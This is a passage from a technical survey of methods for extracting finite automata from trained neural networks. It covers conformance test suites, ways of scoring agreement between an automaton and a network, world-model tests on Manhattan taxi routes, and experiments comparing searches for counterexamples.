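Some methods that produce fewer tests lack this wider coverage. Vaandrager and Melse show this for the H-method, SPY and SPYH. The last two use the assumption about k to infer that two words lead to the same state, and then attach a continuation to only one of them. In one example, a coin (c) unlocks a turnstile and a push (p) locks it again. For k = 1, SPYH produces five tests: cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all of them but goes wrong on cpcp. Pushing a locked turnstile should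 change nothing, so SPYH tests the sequence cpcp only after an initial p, where this faulty machine behaves correctly. After dropping prefixes, the W-method needs six tests here, including cpcp. SPYH therefore uses one test fewer but misses a fault that is only one symbol away from the access words.

It remains open how often real faults lie in the larger domain. Vaandrager and Melse name this as a question for future work.

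### Randomised suites and the record on software

Even for small k, complete suites are often too long to run, so testers commonly sample from an unlimited version. A randomised suite draws an access word, a middle part of random length and a word from W. In Kruger and colleagues' set-up, seven out of eight tests have a middle part of three symbols. The rest are longer, and each further symbol halves the probability, so about one test in 512 has ten or more. The tester gives up the guarantee for a particular k, since it would require recording whether all the necessary words have come up, but some tests go much deeper. According to Kruger and colleagues, randomised suites often find counterexamples faster than complete ones. If the draws are independent, the PAC guarantee also applies, but for a distribution determined by the hypothesis rather than for the reference distribution.

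Vaandrager and Melse report an experiment by Hübner and colleagues (2019), who systematically introduced faults into software for a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W- and Wp-methods detected considerably more faults than conventional random testing, even for behaviour outside the fault domain. This finding need not conflict with the previous result, because the two concern different kinds of random test. A conventional random test reaches a deep state only by chance, while a randomised suite uses an access word to reach it and randomises only what follows.

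The choice of tests can matter a great deal. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, learned a model of the Engine Status Manager, a component of Océ printers and copiers. They used LearnLib, a standard library for automata learning. It built hypotheses effectively but could not find counterexamples to some incorrect ones, so learning would have stopped with a wrong automaton.

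There is no short way to identify every state of the component, so Smeenk and colleagues extended an algorithm for adaptive distinguishing sequences. When no perfect sequence exists, their extension uses one that almost identifies the state and adds separating words for the remaining pairs of states. On average, three tests were enough to verify a state. The final model has 3,410 states and 77 inputs, and learning it took around 60 million queries. At three tests per state, a complete suite for this model would need roughly 61 million words for k = 1 and 4.7 billion for k = 2.

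Smeenk and colleagues constructed a second model directly from the software and established that the two models are equivalent. Both models are finite automata, so they could be compared exactly, and the conclusion did not have to rely on these tests.

Kruger and colleagues tried to shrink the suites by restricting the symbols used in the middle part of each test. In many programs, most inputs do nothing or lead to an error state that the program never leaves. Other inputs, such as a login, matter only at the beginning, and some matter only together with certain other inputs. For each of these three patterns, a rule selects the relevant symbols based on the hypothesis. If it keeps s′ of the s symbols, the factor s^k in the size of the suite falls to s′^k. In a small coffee-machine example, excluding two of the four inputs reduces a suite for k = 2 from 112 tests to 12.

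The restricted suites are complete only under an additional assumption. Apart from error states that the system never leaves, every state must be reachable from an access word with at most k of the selected symbols. In a black-box setting, nobody can check this. Kruger and colleagues therefore draw tests from all three restricted suites and the full one, and use a suite more often after it has found a counterexample. They compared this mixture with the ordinary randomised suite:

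| Models | States | Inputs | Result with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 components of ASML lithography machines | 25–289 | 10–177 | 12 models learned in at least 80% of runs, against 3 |
| 38 implementations of protocols | 15–133 | 7–22 | slightly fewer symbols needed |
| 27 randomly generated automata | 20–60 | 11–31 | about the same |

On the ASML components, where each run had a budget of 100 million symbols, the ordinary randomised suite left behaviour undiscovered in more than a fifth of the runs for 20 of the 23 models. Kruger and colleagues could detect this because they had the correct models. A tester with only the black box would have seen the hypothesis pass a very large number of tests, with no indication that it was missing states.

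### Hidden states in a neural network

We have no useful bound on k for a neural network. Finite precision limits the number of state vectors, but that limit is far too high for any suite to be practical. Many vectors can be equivalent in behaviour, so the network may well have far fewer distinct states, but we can't determine their number from its architecture.

The number of hidden states can be large in practice. L\* adds a state only when it finds words that the network treats differently, so when Weiss and colleagues' hypotheses grew past 30,000 states, the networks had at least that many. For the classical theorem to apply to a ten-state hypothesis from an early round, k would have had to be at least 29,990.

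Assuming a limited depth instead of a limited number of states allows a smaller suite, but networks can still go wrong at depths the suite does not reach. The earlier network that is reliable only up to 19 symbols has 39 states, 37 more than the correct two-state automaton. For k = 37, the W-method's suite has about 825 billion words. All 39 states lie within 18 symbols of the access words, so by the result of Vaandrager and Melse, k = 18 is enough, and the suite then has about 1.6 million words. With k = 17, the suite has 786,431 words, none longer than 19 symbols, and the network passes them all.

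A randomised suite does not necessarily solve this problem. With the length distribution that Kruger and colleagues use, fewer than one test in 250,000 would reach 20 symbols. A tester could choose a distribution with longer words, but would need some reason to suspect a fault that depends on length. The tester also lacks the final check that Smeenk and colleagues had, because a trained network has no program text from which to build a second automaton of manageable size.

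Without any assumption about the network, passing a complete suite for k still proves that the network either is equivalent to the hypothesis or has more than n + k states. With the W-, Wp- or HSI-method, the second case also requires at least one state of the network to lie more than k symbols away from every access word. If the network's language is not regular, the second case holds for every k.

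Neither case gives a bound on the disagreement rate. The network that passes all 786,431 tests for k = 17 has a disagreement rate of 40.5% when word lengths are uniform between 1 and 100.

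## Ways of scoring agreement between automaton and network

A conformance test suite or a sampling check either passes or fails an automaton, and many extracted automata fail. Researchers therefore also report scores for how closely the automaton matches the network. These scores measure different things, and each is misleading on some inputs.

### Counting words

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of N test words on which automaton and network give the same answer:

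agreement = 1 − (number of disagreements) / N.

If the words are drawn from the reference distribution, this estimates 1 − d, and the binomial calculations above give the margin of error.

If a network accepts exactly the words over {a, b, c, d} that begin with abc, it accepts only one in 64 words of four or more random letters. An automaton that rejects everything therefore agrees with the network on 98.4% of such words, although it misses every accepted word. An automaton that accepts every word beginning with ab has most of the rule right but agrees on only 95.3%.

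Scores that treat accepted and rejected words separately avoid this. Let TP be the number of words that both machines accept, TN the number that both reject, FP the number that only the automaton accepts and FN the number that only the network accepts. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the automaton's accepted words that the network accepts too
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the network's accepted words that the automaton accepts too
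- F-measure = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of the network's rejected words that the automaton rejects too
- balanced agreement = (recall + specificity) / 2

| The automaton accepts | Agreement | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 98.4% | undefined | 0% | undefined | 50% |
| everything | 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% | 3.1% | 50% |
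| words beginning with ab | 95.3% | 25% | 100% | 40% | 97.6% |
| words beginning with abca | 98.8% | 100% | 25% | 40% | 62.5% |

An automaton can get perfect recall by accepting every word, and perfect precision by accepting only one word that the network also accepts. The last two automata have the same F-measure, though one accepts too many words and the other too few. The ab automaton has a balanced agreement of 97.6%, even though the network rejects three quarters of the words that this automaton accepts.

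Which error matters depends on the purpose. Using a proof that the automaton accepts no forbidden words to show the same for the network requires 100% recall on all words, not only the test words. Precision does not matter for this purpose.

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov (2013), in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, recommend these scores for comparing two state machines, but calculate them on the W-method's test suite rather than on random words. Random walks through a machine mostly visit the parts that are easiest to reach, and random strings rarely belong to the language of a realistic program. Since they can see both machines, they can calculate the number of extra states k.

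In their example, the reference is a model of a small text editor and the other machine has one more state. The suite for k = 1 has 52 words. Both machines accept 3 of them, both reject 45, and only the reference accepts the remaining 4. Plain agreement is 92.3%, but recall is 0.43 and balanced agreement is 0.71. With a network, k is unknown. Scores computed on a suite also don't estimate probabilities, because the words aren't drawn at random.

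### Where the disagreements lie

Calculating the agreement rate separately for each word length can reveal a fault that an average over all words hides. The earlier network classifies words by whether they have an even number of a's, but does so correctly only up to 19 symbols. Its agreement with the two-state automaton is 100% at every length up to 19 and 50% at every length from 20, which exposes the fault if the test includes words that long. A breakdown by length does not help if a network misclassifies all words that begin with one particular sequence of ten a's and b's, because agreement is then 99.9% at every length from ten upwards, which looks like occasional random errors.

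A low fidelity score on long words can also result from the network's errors, because every word that the automaton classifies correctly and the network misclassifies lowers the score. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that rules extracted from RNNs classified longer sequences more precisely than the RNNs did.

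Another option is to weight disagreements by length, which can be done by defining the distance between the two machines as 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest counterexample. This suits a user who cares most about short inputs, but it does not reflect the number of disagreements. Two machines that differ only on the word a have a distance of ½, while the two-state automaton and the network that starts to fail at 20 symbols have a distance of about one in a million, even though they disagree on infinitely many words.

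Weights can also come from usage logs, which then serve as the reference distribution. Each disagreement counts as often as users entered that word, so words that nobody has entered yet have no weight. If no customer of Mayr's web shop had ever emptied the cart and then tried to buy, the network's error on that sequence would not affect the score.

### Steps and runs

If a network gives a verdict or a prediction after every symbol, agreement can be measured per step or per run. Agreement per step is the share of all positions at which the automaton and the network agree, while agreement per run is the share of words on which they agree at every position.

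If the automaton and network agree on 99.9% of steps and each run has 1,000 steps, a run contains one disagreement on average. If disagreements are independent, the probability that a run has none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

When disagreements at different steps are not independent, the same rate per step is compatible with almost any rate per run. If every run has exactly one disagreement, perhaps because a fault always occurs at the 500th symbol, no run is error-free. If all the disagreements fall in one run out of a thousand, and that run is wrong at every step, 99.9% of runs are error-free.

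An automaton's errors may plausibly bunch together, because a machine that has entered a wrong state may keep disagreeing with the network. Suppose the automaton has the same small chance of entering a wrong state at every symbol and disagrees with the network from then on. Agreement on 99.9% of steps then corresponds to a chance of about two in a million per symbol, and about 99.8% of the runs have no errors.

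Measuring agreement per step and agreement per run separately is safer than calculating one from the other. Agreement per run can be misleading because it is 0% both for an automaton that errs once in every run and for one that errs at every step. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the runs are.

### Networks that output probabilities

A language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol, including a stop symbol that ends the word. The corresponding automaton is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), which has ordinary transitions and, for each state, a table of next-symbol probabilities. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapted L\* to extract PDFAs from RNNs.

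Each entry in the L\* table is now the probability the network assigns to the column's last symbol, given the row word followed by the rest of the column. Probabilities of whole words would not work, because they are close to zero for all long words, which would make the rows of long words look alike.

An RNN may never give exactly the same probabilities twice, so the learner treats two rows as equal if their corresponding entries all differ by at most a tolerance t. This relation is not transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.18 is close to both 0.10 and 0.26, but those two are not close to each other. The learner therefore groups the rows so that all rows in a group are close to each other and each symbol leads from one group to only one group. Each group becomes a state, whose probabilities are averages over the group's rows, weighted by how likely the network is to produce each row's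 word.

For an equivalence query, Weiss and colleagues draw up to 500 words in total from the network and the hypothesis automaton, and compare the two models' next-symbol probabilities after every prefix. Any prefix where the probabilities differ by more than t is a counterexample. If the learner runs out of time or space, it still returns an automaton that is within t of the network on the words in its table.

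They use two scores to compare the result with the network:

- The word error rate (WER) is the share of positions at which the two machines have different most likely next symbols.
- The normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares rankings. Let a₁, …, a₅ be the automaton's five most likely next symbols, b₁, …, b₅ the network's, and p(x) the probability that the network gives to symbol x. Then

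NDCG = Σ p(aⱼ)/log₂(j + 1) ÷ Σ p(bⱼ)/log₂(j + 1), with j running from 1 to 5.

It is 1 if the automaton ranks the symbols as the network does.

WER depends only on which symbol is most probable. If the network gives a and b probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, an automaton that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 counts as wrong, and one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 counts as right. NDCG can be high even if the symbol ranked first is always wrong. Suppose the network gives 0.40 to a, 0.35 to b and 0.25 to the stop symbol, and the automaton ranks b first and a second. NDCG over the top two symbols is then 0.97, but WER is 100%.

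The tolerance t can also be misleading. Weiss and colleagues use "total variation distance" for the largest difference in probability on any single symbol, but the term usually means half the sum of the absolute differences over all symbols. Suppose the network gives probability 0.1 to each of ten symbols, and the automaton gives 0.1 to each of ten others. No symbol's probability differs by more than 0.1, so the two count as equal at t = 0.1, even though they never produce the same symbol. Their total variation distance in the usual sense is 1, the maximum.

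Weiss and colleagues trained RNNs on ten languages from SPiCe, a sequence-prediction competition, and on ten small languages with known automata. They compared their automata with, among others, n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols. All of the scores use words drawn from the network. The following are some of the results, with t = 0.1 unless the table gives another value:

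| Language | Symbols | States | WER | WER of best n-gram | NDCG | NDCG of best n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.376 | 0.337 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| SPiCe 1, t = 0.05 | 20 | 152 | 0.093 | 0.337 | 0.971 | 0.897 |
| SPiCe 3 | 10 | 675 | 0.327 | 0.460 | 0.928 | 0.847 |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 0.593 | 0.285 | 0.644 | 0.888 |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 4,999 | 0.442 | 0.079 | 0.716 | 0.977 |
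| A language that depends on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s are even | 2 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.189 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

The first automaton has a single state, so it makes the same prediction after every prefix. It still passed the equivalence query and has an NDCG of 0.891. With 20 symbols, most probabilities are small, so a tolerance of 0.1 is very loose.

On the small languages, the learner recovered the structure of the known automata. On the SPiCe languages, the learner scored best on three, a method that extracts weighted automata scored best on one, and n-grams scored best on the other six. These results do not fit the conference abstract of *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, which claims scores at least as good as those of n-grams. However, an n-gram with a good score is not necessarily a good explanation. For example, the n-gram with the lowest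 WER for SPiCe 14 is a table with 125,572 entries.

Neither WER nor NDCG limits how far apart the two machines can be over a whole run, but the usual total variation distance does. Call it τ. One can link a random symbol from the network to a random symbol from the automaton in such a way that they differ with probability τ. If the distance is at most τ after every word, linked runs of L symbols are therefore identical with probability at least (1 − τ)^L, and the probabilities of any event within L symbols differ by at most

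1 − (1 − τ)^L ≤ Lτ.

With τ = 0.001 and L = 1,000, the runs are identical at least 37% of the time. This matches the figure from the independent case, but doesn't require independence because the limit holds after every word. A sample can only show that most runs stay within the limit. If a share η of the network's runs exceeds it at some point, the bound on the probability that the runs differ increases by η.

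Weiss and colleagues' tolerance gives a much weaker bound. With 20 symbols plus the stop symbol, t = 0.1 guarantees only that τ is at most 21 × 0.1 / 2 = 1.05, which is true of any two distributions.

### Comparing states and transitions

Two machines can also be similar or different in structure. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov compare labelled transition systems, which are automata that simply lack a transition for any symbol that is impossible in a state. Their method gives every pair of states p and q a similarity score:

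S(p, q) = ½ · Σ (1 + 0.6 · S(p′, q′)) / (number of symbols possible in p or q).

The sum runs over the symbols possible in both states, and p′ and q′ are the states the symbol leads to. The factor, 0.6 in an example, reduces the influence of distant states. The scores depend on one another, so the method solves a system of linear equations. It then does the same for incoming transitions and averages the two results. The pairs with the highest scores serve as landmarks for matching the other states, and the method finally produces a list of missing and extra states and transitions.

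This version doesn't suit a DFA with a transition for every symbol in every state, because the formula then gives every pair the same value, 0.71. If the DFA has a rejecting state that it never leaves, one would have to remove that state first. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov describe another version for automata with accepting states.

Structural similarity does not imply similar behaviour. Making Odd instead of Even the accepting state of the earlier two-state automaton leaves all transitions unchanged, but the two versions disagree on every word. Conversely, the 39-state automaton that counts up to 19 shares little structure with the two-state one, but they hardly ever disagree when coin tosses decide word length.

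A network has no state diagram, so this method can only compare an extracted automaton with another automaton, such as one from a second extraction run. Muškardin and colleagues instead compare the network's state vectors with the states of a known automaton. They trained 1,350 RNNs on regular languages, ran the same words through each network and the correct automaton, and labelled every state vector with the automaton's current state. Then they clustered the vectors without using the labels and checked whether all the vectors in each cluster had the same label.

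In most cases each cluster contained vectors from only one automaton state, at least approximately, and in well-trained networks a linear classifier could also separate the vectors by state. The number of clusters matters too, because clusters of one vector each would never mix two states but would be useless as a description. A network that Muškardin and colleagues constructed by hand from an automaton has one cluster for each combination of state and symbol, so it has many more clusters than the automaton has states.

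### Merging and separating states

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test the states using only the network's outputs. Following the Myhill–Nerode theorem, they check whether the network allows the same continuations after two words that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two words that lead to different states. They use the correct automaton, so their tests measure accuracy. The same tests measure fidelity when used with an extracted automaton.

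They begin with a game that shows why looking one symbol ahead is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that is not full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, but its next move is valid in more than 99% of all states. It may take hundreds of moves before two positions can be told apart, when a column fills up in one of them.

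Their tests therefore use longer continuations. The network allows a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above a cut-off, in most experiments 0.01. For two states q₁ and q₂, the boundary B contains the shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂. For words s₁ and s₂ that lead to these states, the network's own boundary B′ contains the shortest continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂. There are three scores:

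- Distinction recall is the share of B that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂.
- Distinction precision is the share of B′ that is valid from q₁ but not from q₂.
- Compression precision applies when both words lead to the same state. It is 1 if B′ is empty and 0 otherwise.

The network allows too many continuations to check them all. To score compression, Vafa and colleagues draw 30 continuations from the network after s₁ and check whether it also allows them after s₂. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0, and missed failures can only make the average too high.

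The model of the disc game would have perfect compression because it treats all words alike, but its distinction recall would be 0. A model that treated every word differently would have perfect distinction recall but poor compression, so the two scores need to be read together.

#### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment uses the street map of Manhattan as the automaton, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each word consists of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and each state combines the current intersection with the destination. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on the shortest routes between real taxi pickups and drop-offs, on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks.

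Another test of the networks used detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, a random legal turn replaced the network's choice, and the network continued from there.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
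| Shortest, with noise | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. If routes have about 50 steps and errors are independent, a network that produces valid routes 96% to 99% of the time makes one illegal turn in roughly 1,200 to 5,000. When origins and destinations were chosen at random, only 65% to 80% of the routes were valid.

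These networks scored well on the usual measures of whether a network has learned the map. A simple classifier could read the current intersection from their internal vectors at least 91% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. Yet even the network trained on random walks treated two routes to the same state differently half of the time. That network's compression precision was 100% when Vafa and colleagues looked only one symbol ahead.

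The compression test is strict because a single failure in 1,500 comparisons (30 continuations of 50 steps) is enough to fail it. A network with an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of failing each comparison would pass about 47% of the time. A legal turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other would also count as a failure, although the difference hardly affects the network's behaviour.

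Vafa and colleagues found evidence that the networks' errors are not just occasional random departures from a correct map. They reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by each network, using real streets wherever possible and inventing one only when a route left the real map. The map for the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one.

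The detour results show that the incoherence can matter in practice. With a 10% chance of a detour at each step, the two networks trained on shortest routes almost never reached the destination by a valid route. The network trained on random walks did much better, so a network with a compression precision of 0.50 can still be fairly robust.

The tests also distinguished between two networks trained on the board game Othello that had similar scores on the usual measures. The network trained on tournament games had a compression precision of 0.00 and completed 5% of games legally with 10% random detours. The network trained on synthetic games had a compression precision of 0.98 and completed 97% under the same conditions. Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved all the fully specified puzzles but had a compression precision of 0.21.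 Vafa and colleagues didn't have access to the models' probabilities, so they asked the models whether each further statement was possible. These scores therefore also depend on how well the models answer such questions.

#### Later tests

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) returned to the random walks in Manhattan. Their method, NextLat, trains a transformer to predict the next symbol, and also to predict its own next internal vector from the current vector and that symbol. This encourages the network to update its memory as an automaton does. They compared NextLat with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several symbols ahead, MTP and JTP. For all four networks, 100% of the predicted next turns were legal.

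| Training | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% |
| MTP | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% |
| JTP | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% |

The ordinary network had a higher compression score than the earlier network trained on random walks. It also produced more valid routes with detours, but slightly fewer without them. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. JTP had half the compression score of ordinary training but handled detours slightly better. Compression therefore does not reliably predict which network will handle detours better.

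*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the two tests to neuron activations in transformers that write out intermediate steps. For two prompts, it divides the number of neurons active on both by the number active on at least one. This overlap is the compression score if the prompts lead to the same state, and 1 minus the overlap is the distinction score if they lead to different states. The study concludes that these transformers recover the automaton. However, a high overlap does not establish that the outputs agree, since two prompts can share 95% of their active neurons and still get different answers because of the other 5%.

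*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) objects that tests on a single fixed task, including those of Vafa and colleagues, do not reflect how people use large models by adapting them to new tasks. It proposes training a model repeatedly on small artificial data sets and checking whether what it learns is consistent with the states of the supposed automaton. The objection implies that an extracted automaton's fidelity score applies only to the network as it was when tested, and that further training can make the score obsolete.

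## Experiments comparing searches for counterexamples

Several studies have tested how well equivalence oracles find disagreements between the network and the hypothesis by running different oracles on the same trained networks. They use networks trained on known languages, so the counterexamples can be sorted into two kinds. Some are words that the network classifies correctly and the hypothesis does not, and these lead L\* towards the intended automaton. Others are words that the network misclassifies. Once L\* has reached the intended automaton, only the network's errors can refute it, and an oracle that accepts at this point may have failed to find them.

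### Searching through the network's state vectors

The white-box oracle of Weiss and colleagues divides the space of the network's state vectors into regions and explores the regions and the hypothesis in parallel:

1. Start with the network's initial vector and the start state of the hypothesis, and link the vector's region to that state.
2. Give the network and the hypothesis the same next symbol, trying every symbol of the alphabet. If the new vector lies in an unvisited region, link that region to the current hypothesis state and continue from there. If the region is already linked to this state, go no further along this path.
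3. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on any word along the way, return it as a counterexample.
4. If a word v leads into a region that an earlier word u has linked to a different hypothesis state, there is a conflict. The hypothesis has no redundant states, so some continuation s distinguishes the two states. Run the network on us and vs. If the hypothesis is wrong about one of these words, return it as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network treats u and v differently even though they share a region, so split the region and start again.
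5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

The oracle splits a region by training a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that places a boundary between two groups of points. Each split adds only one region, so the partition stays small enough to explore. When several counterexamples are available, the oracle returns the shortest, because long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without improving it much.

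The oracle can miss errors because it continues exploring only from the first vector it finds in each region. For example, the earlier network correctly recognises an even number of a's only up to 19 symbols. If the hypothesis is the two-state automaton and there is a single region, the words ε and a cause a conflict, and the oracle splits the region. If the new boundary separates the vectors for even and odd numbers of a's, the oracle next runs only ε, a, b, aa and ab, finds no conflict and accepts the hypothesis, missing the failure at 20 symbols. These five words are the same as the W-method's suite for k = 0.

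Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by making the first split much finer than the later ones. It halves the space along up to ten dimensions, producing up to 1,024 regions. They also give the oracle one accepted and one rejected word to check at every query, because the oracle might otherwise accept a single-state automaton.

These precautions did not always work. In 54 extractions from networks trained on random regular languages, the oracle once accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM whose training language needed five states. Their agreement is known only as part of an average over three networks. If the other two automata matched their networks perfectly, the two-state one agreed with its network on about 79% of ten-symbol words and would have had less than a 1% chance of passing a test on 20 such words. In the journal version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues added such a check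 for small languages, testing 100 random words of up to ten symbols before each acceptance.

### Brackets and email addresses

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues tested whether the white-box search was worth the effort compared with drawing random words. They used the language of balanced brackets, with an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on nearly 45,000 words with up to 11 levels of nesting, until both networks classified all training words correctly. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

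Nearly all the hypotheses handled brackets up to a certain depth, and a counterexample typically raised that depth by one.

| Network | Oracle | Agreement with the network on training words | Nesting depth reached | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | White-box | 99.98% | 8 | 10 |
| GRU | Random words | 87.12% | 2 | 2 |
| LSTM | White-box | 99.98% | 8 | 9 |
| LSTM | Random words | 94.19% | 3 | 3 |

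The white-box oracle took between 1 and 14 seconds to find each counterexample. The second-to-last counterexample for the GRU was an unbalanced word that the network wrongly accepted, an error the training words had not revealed. The random sampler found no such word.

How the sampler chose words explains part of the gap. It drew up to 1,000 words of each length, shortest first. To refute an automaton that handles two levels of nesting, it needed a balanced word with at least three levels, assuming the network classified such words correctly. Only about one in 34,000 random words of 20 symbols qualifies, compared with about one in 590 words of 50 symbols. The sampler took 231.5 seconds to find a counterexample of 24 symbols for the LSTM, so it spent most of its time on lengths where success was unlikely. Longer words would have helped less at the next level, because only one in 12,700 random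 words of 50 symbols is balanced with at least four levels.

This procedure also differs from Angluin's PAC schedule, so the comparison doesn't tell us how PAC sampling would have performed.

The agreement figures also depend on the test words. More than half of the training words were balanced, and the random sampler's automaton for the GRU disagreed with the network on 12.9% of the training words. An automaton limited to two levels of nesting would disagree with a correct network on only one in 34,000 random words of 20 symbols.

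The contrast was greater for an LSTM trained on simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly. Starting from the valid address 0@m.com, the white-box oracle found seven further counterexamples, each within about eight seconds. Three were words that the network wrongly accepted, 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, which contain no @. The random sampler found no counterexamples in 400 seconds beyond the address it had been given. The alphabet has 38 symbols, so only about one random word in 2.1 million ends in .net.

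However, the white-box search did not produce a useful automaton for this network. The last hypothesis had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training words was little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

On a third network, the search succeeded at both tasks. The target language consisted of words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters in between. L\* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds, and 85 seconds later the oracle refuted it by finding that the network accepted aca11, which lacks the digits 2 to 5. When the time ran out after 400 seconds, the hypothesis had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training word and on more than 99.9% of random words at every length tested.

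### Easier languages and fixed partitions

Random sampling looks better in the journal version, where Weiss and colleagues used it as the only oracle for the Tomita grammars, a long-standing benchmark of seven small languages over {0, 1}. With up to 1,000 words per query, it recovered all seven intended automata. It took about ten seconds per language, while the white-box extraction took less than one second. For three of the languages, the first counterexample in the white-box extraction came from the added random words. Random sampling is enough when an incorrect hypothesis misclassifies many ordinary words, but brackets and email addresses are difficult because random words almost never belong to the language.

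The journal version also covers 180 networks trained on 30 random languages, with 30 seconds for each white-box extraction. In every group of networks with perfect test scores, the extracted automata agreed perfectly with their networks on samples of words with up to 1,000 symbols. The least accurate group, LSTMs with 50 units per layer trained on ten-state languages, classified 91% of their test words correctly on average. The automata extracted from this group had 68 states on average and agreed with the networks on 88% to 92% of the words, depending on word length.

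Weiss and colleagues used the same networks to test what the search for counterexamples adds to the partition. They collected 5,000 state vectors from each network, grouped them into between 1 and 31 clusters with k-means clustering, and kept the best of the seven resulting automata. This worked about as well as the white-box oracle for GRUs trained on five-state languages. For the least accurate LSTMs, agreement was only 65% to 67%. Even for LSTMs with 100 units and perfect test scores on five-state languages, agreement was 81% to 83%, compared with 100% for the white-box extraction. The white-box oracle splits a region whenever a conflict shows that it contains different behaviours, but a partition fixed in advance cannot be corrected in this way.

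### Testing automata that other oracles accepted

Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, returned to black-box testing, but with words built from the hypothesis. They found counterexamples to automata that other methods had accepted as correct. A fuller account is in the thesis by Muškardin (2024), *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, which compares three oracles:

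- the white-box oracle, in its original implementation
- PAC sampling with Angluin's schedule
- random-W, a randomised suite based on the W-method

The networks for the main comparison had two layers of 50 units and classified all their training and test words correctly. Each extraction had 500 seconds. The table gives the size of the final automaton for each Tomita grammar:

| Training language | States needed | White-box | PAC sampling | Random-W |
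|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only 1s | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2. Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3. No odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4. No 000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6. Difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7. 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be missing | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

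Random-W found errors in six of the seven networks, even though all seven had perfect scores. For grammar 3, it made 85 corrections to the hypothesis, while each of the other oracles made three and then accepted the intended automaton.

These results also differ from those of 2018, because PAC sampling produced larger automata than the white-box oracle for four of the seven grammars. For grammar 7, which needs five states, the white-box oracle accepted an automaton with two. Grammar 7 is one of the three grammars for which the experiments in the journal version needed random words to find the first counterexample. For grammar 5, the white-box oracle's automaton has one more state than the language needs, although Muškardin reports that this oracle exposed network errors only for grammar 6.

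Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate. A larger automaton captures more of the network's distinctions, but it doesn't necessarily agree with the network more often. The 134-state automaton for email addresses was larger than the earlier hypotheses and still nearly useless on the training words. The thesis gives no agreement rates for the Tomita automata, so we can't tell from the table how often the 3,945-state automaton for grammar 3 matches the network on words where the five-state one doesn't.

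#### Refuting the bracket automata

Muškardin acknowledges that size is an imperfect measure and adds a more direct test, in which one oracle searches for counterexamples to an automaton that another has accepted. He trained networks on balanced brackets with limited nesting. The white-box oracle found two counterexamples, `))` and `(())`, and then accepted the next hypothesis. Random-W refuted that hypothesis in 4.6 seconds and then found more counterexamples, each in less than five seconds. The white-box oracle had found nine and ten counterexamples on the two bracket networks from 2018, so its success seems to depend heavily on the particular network.

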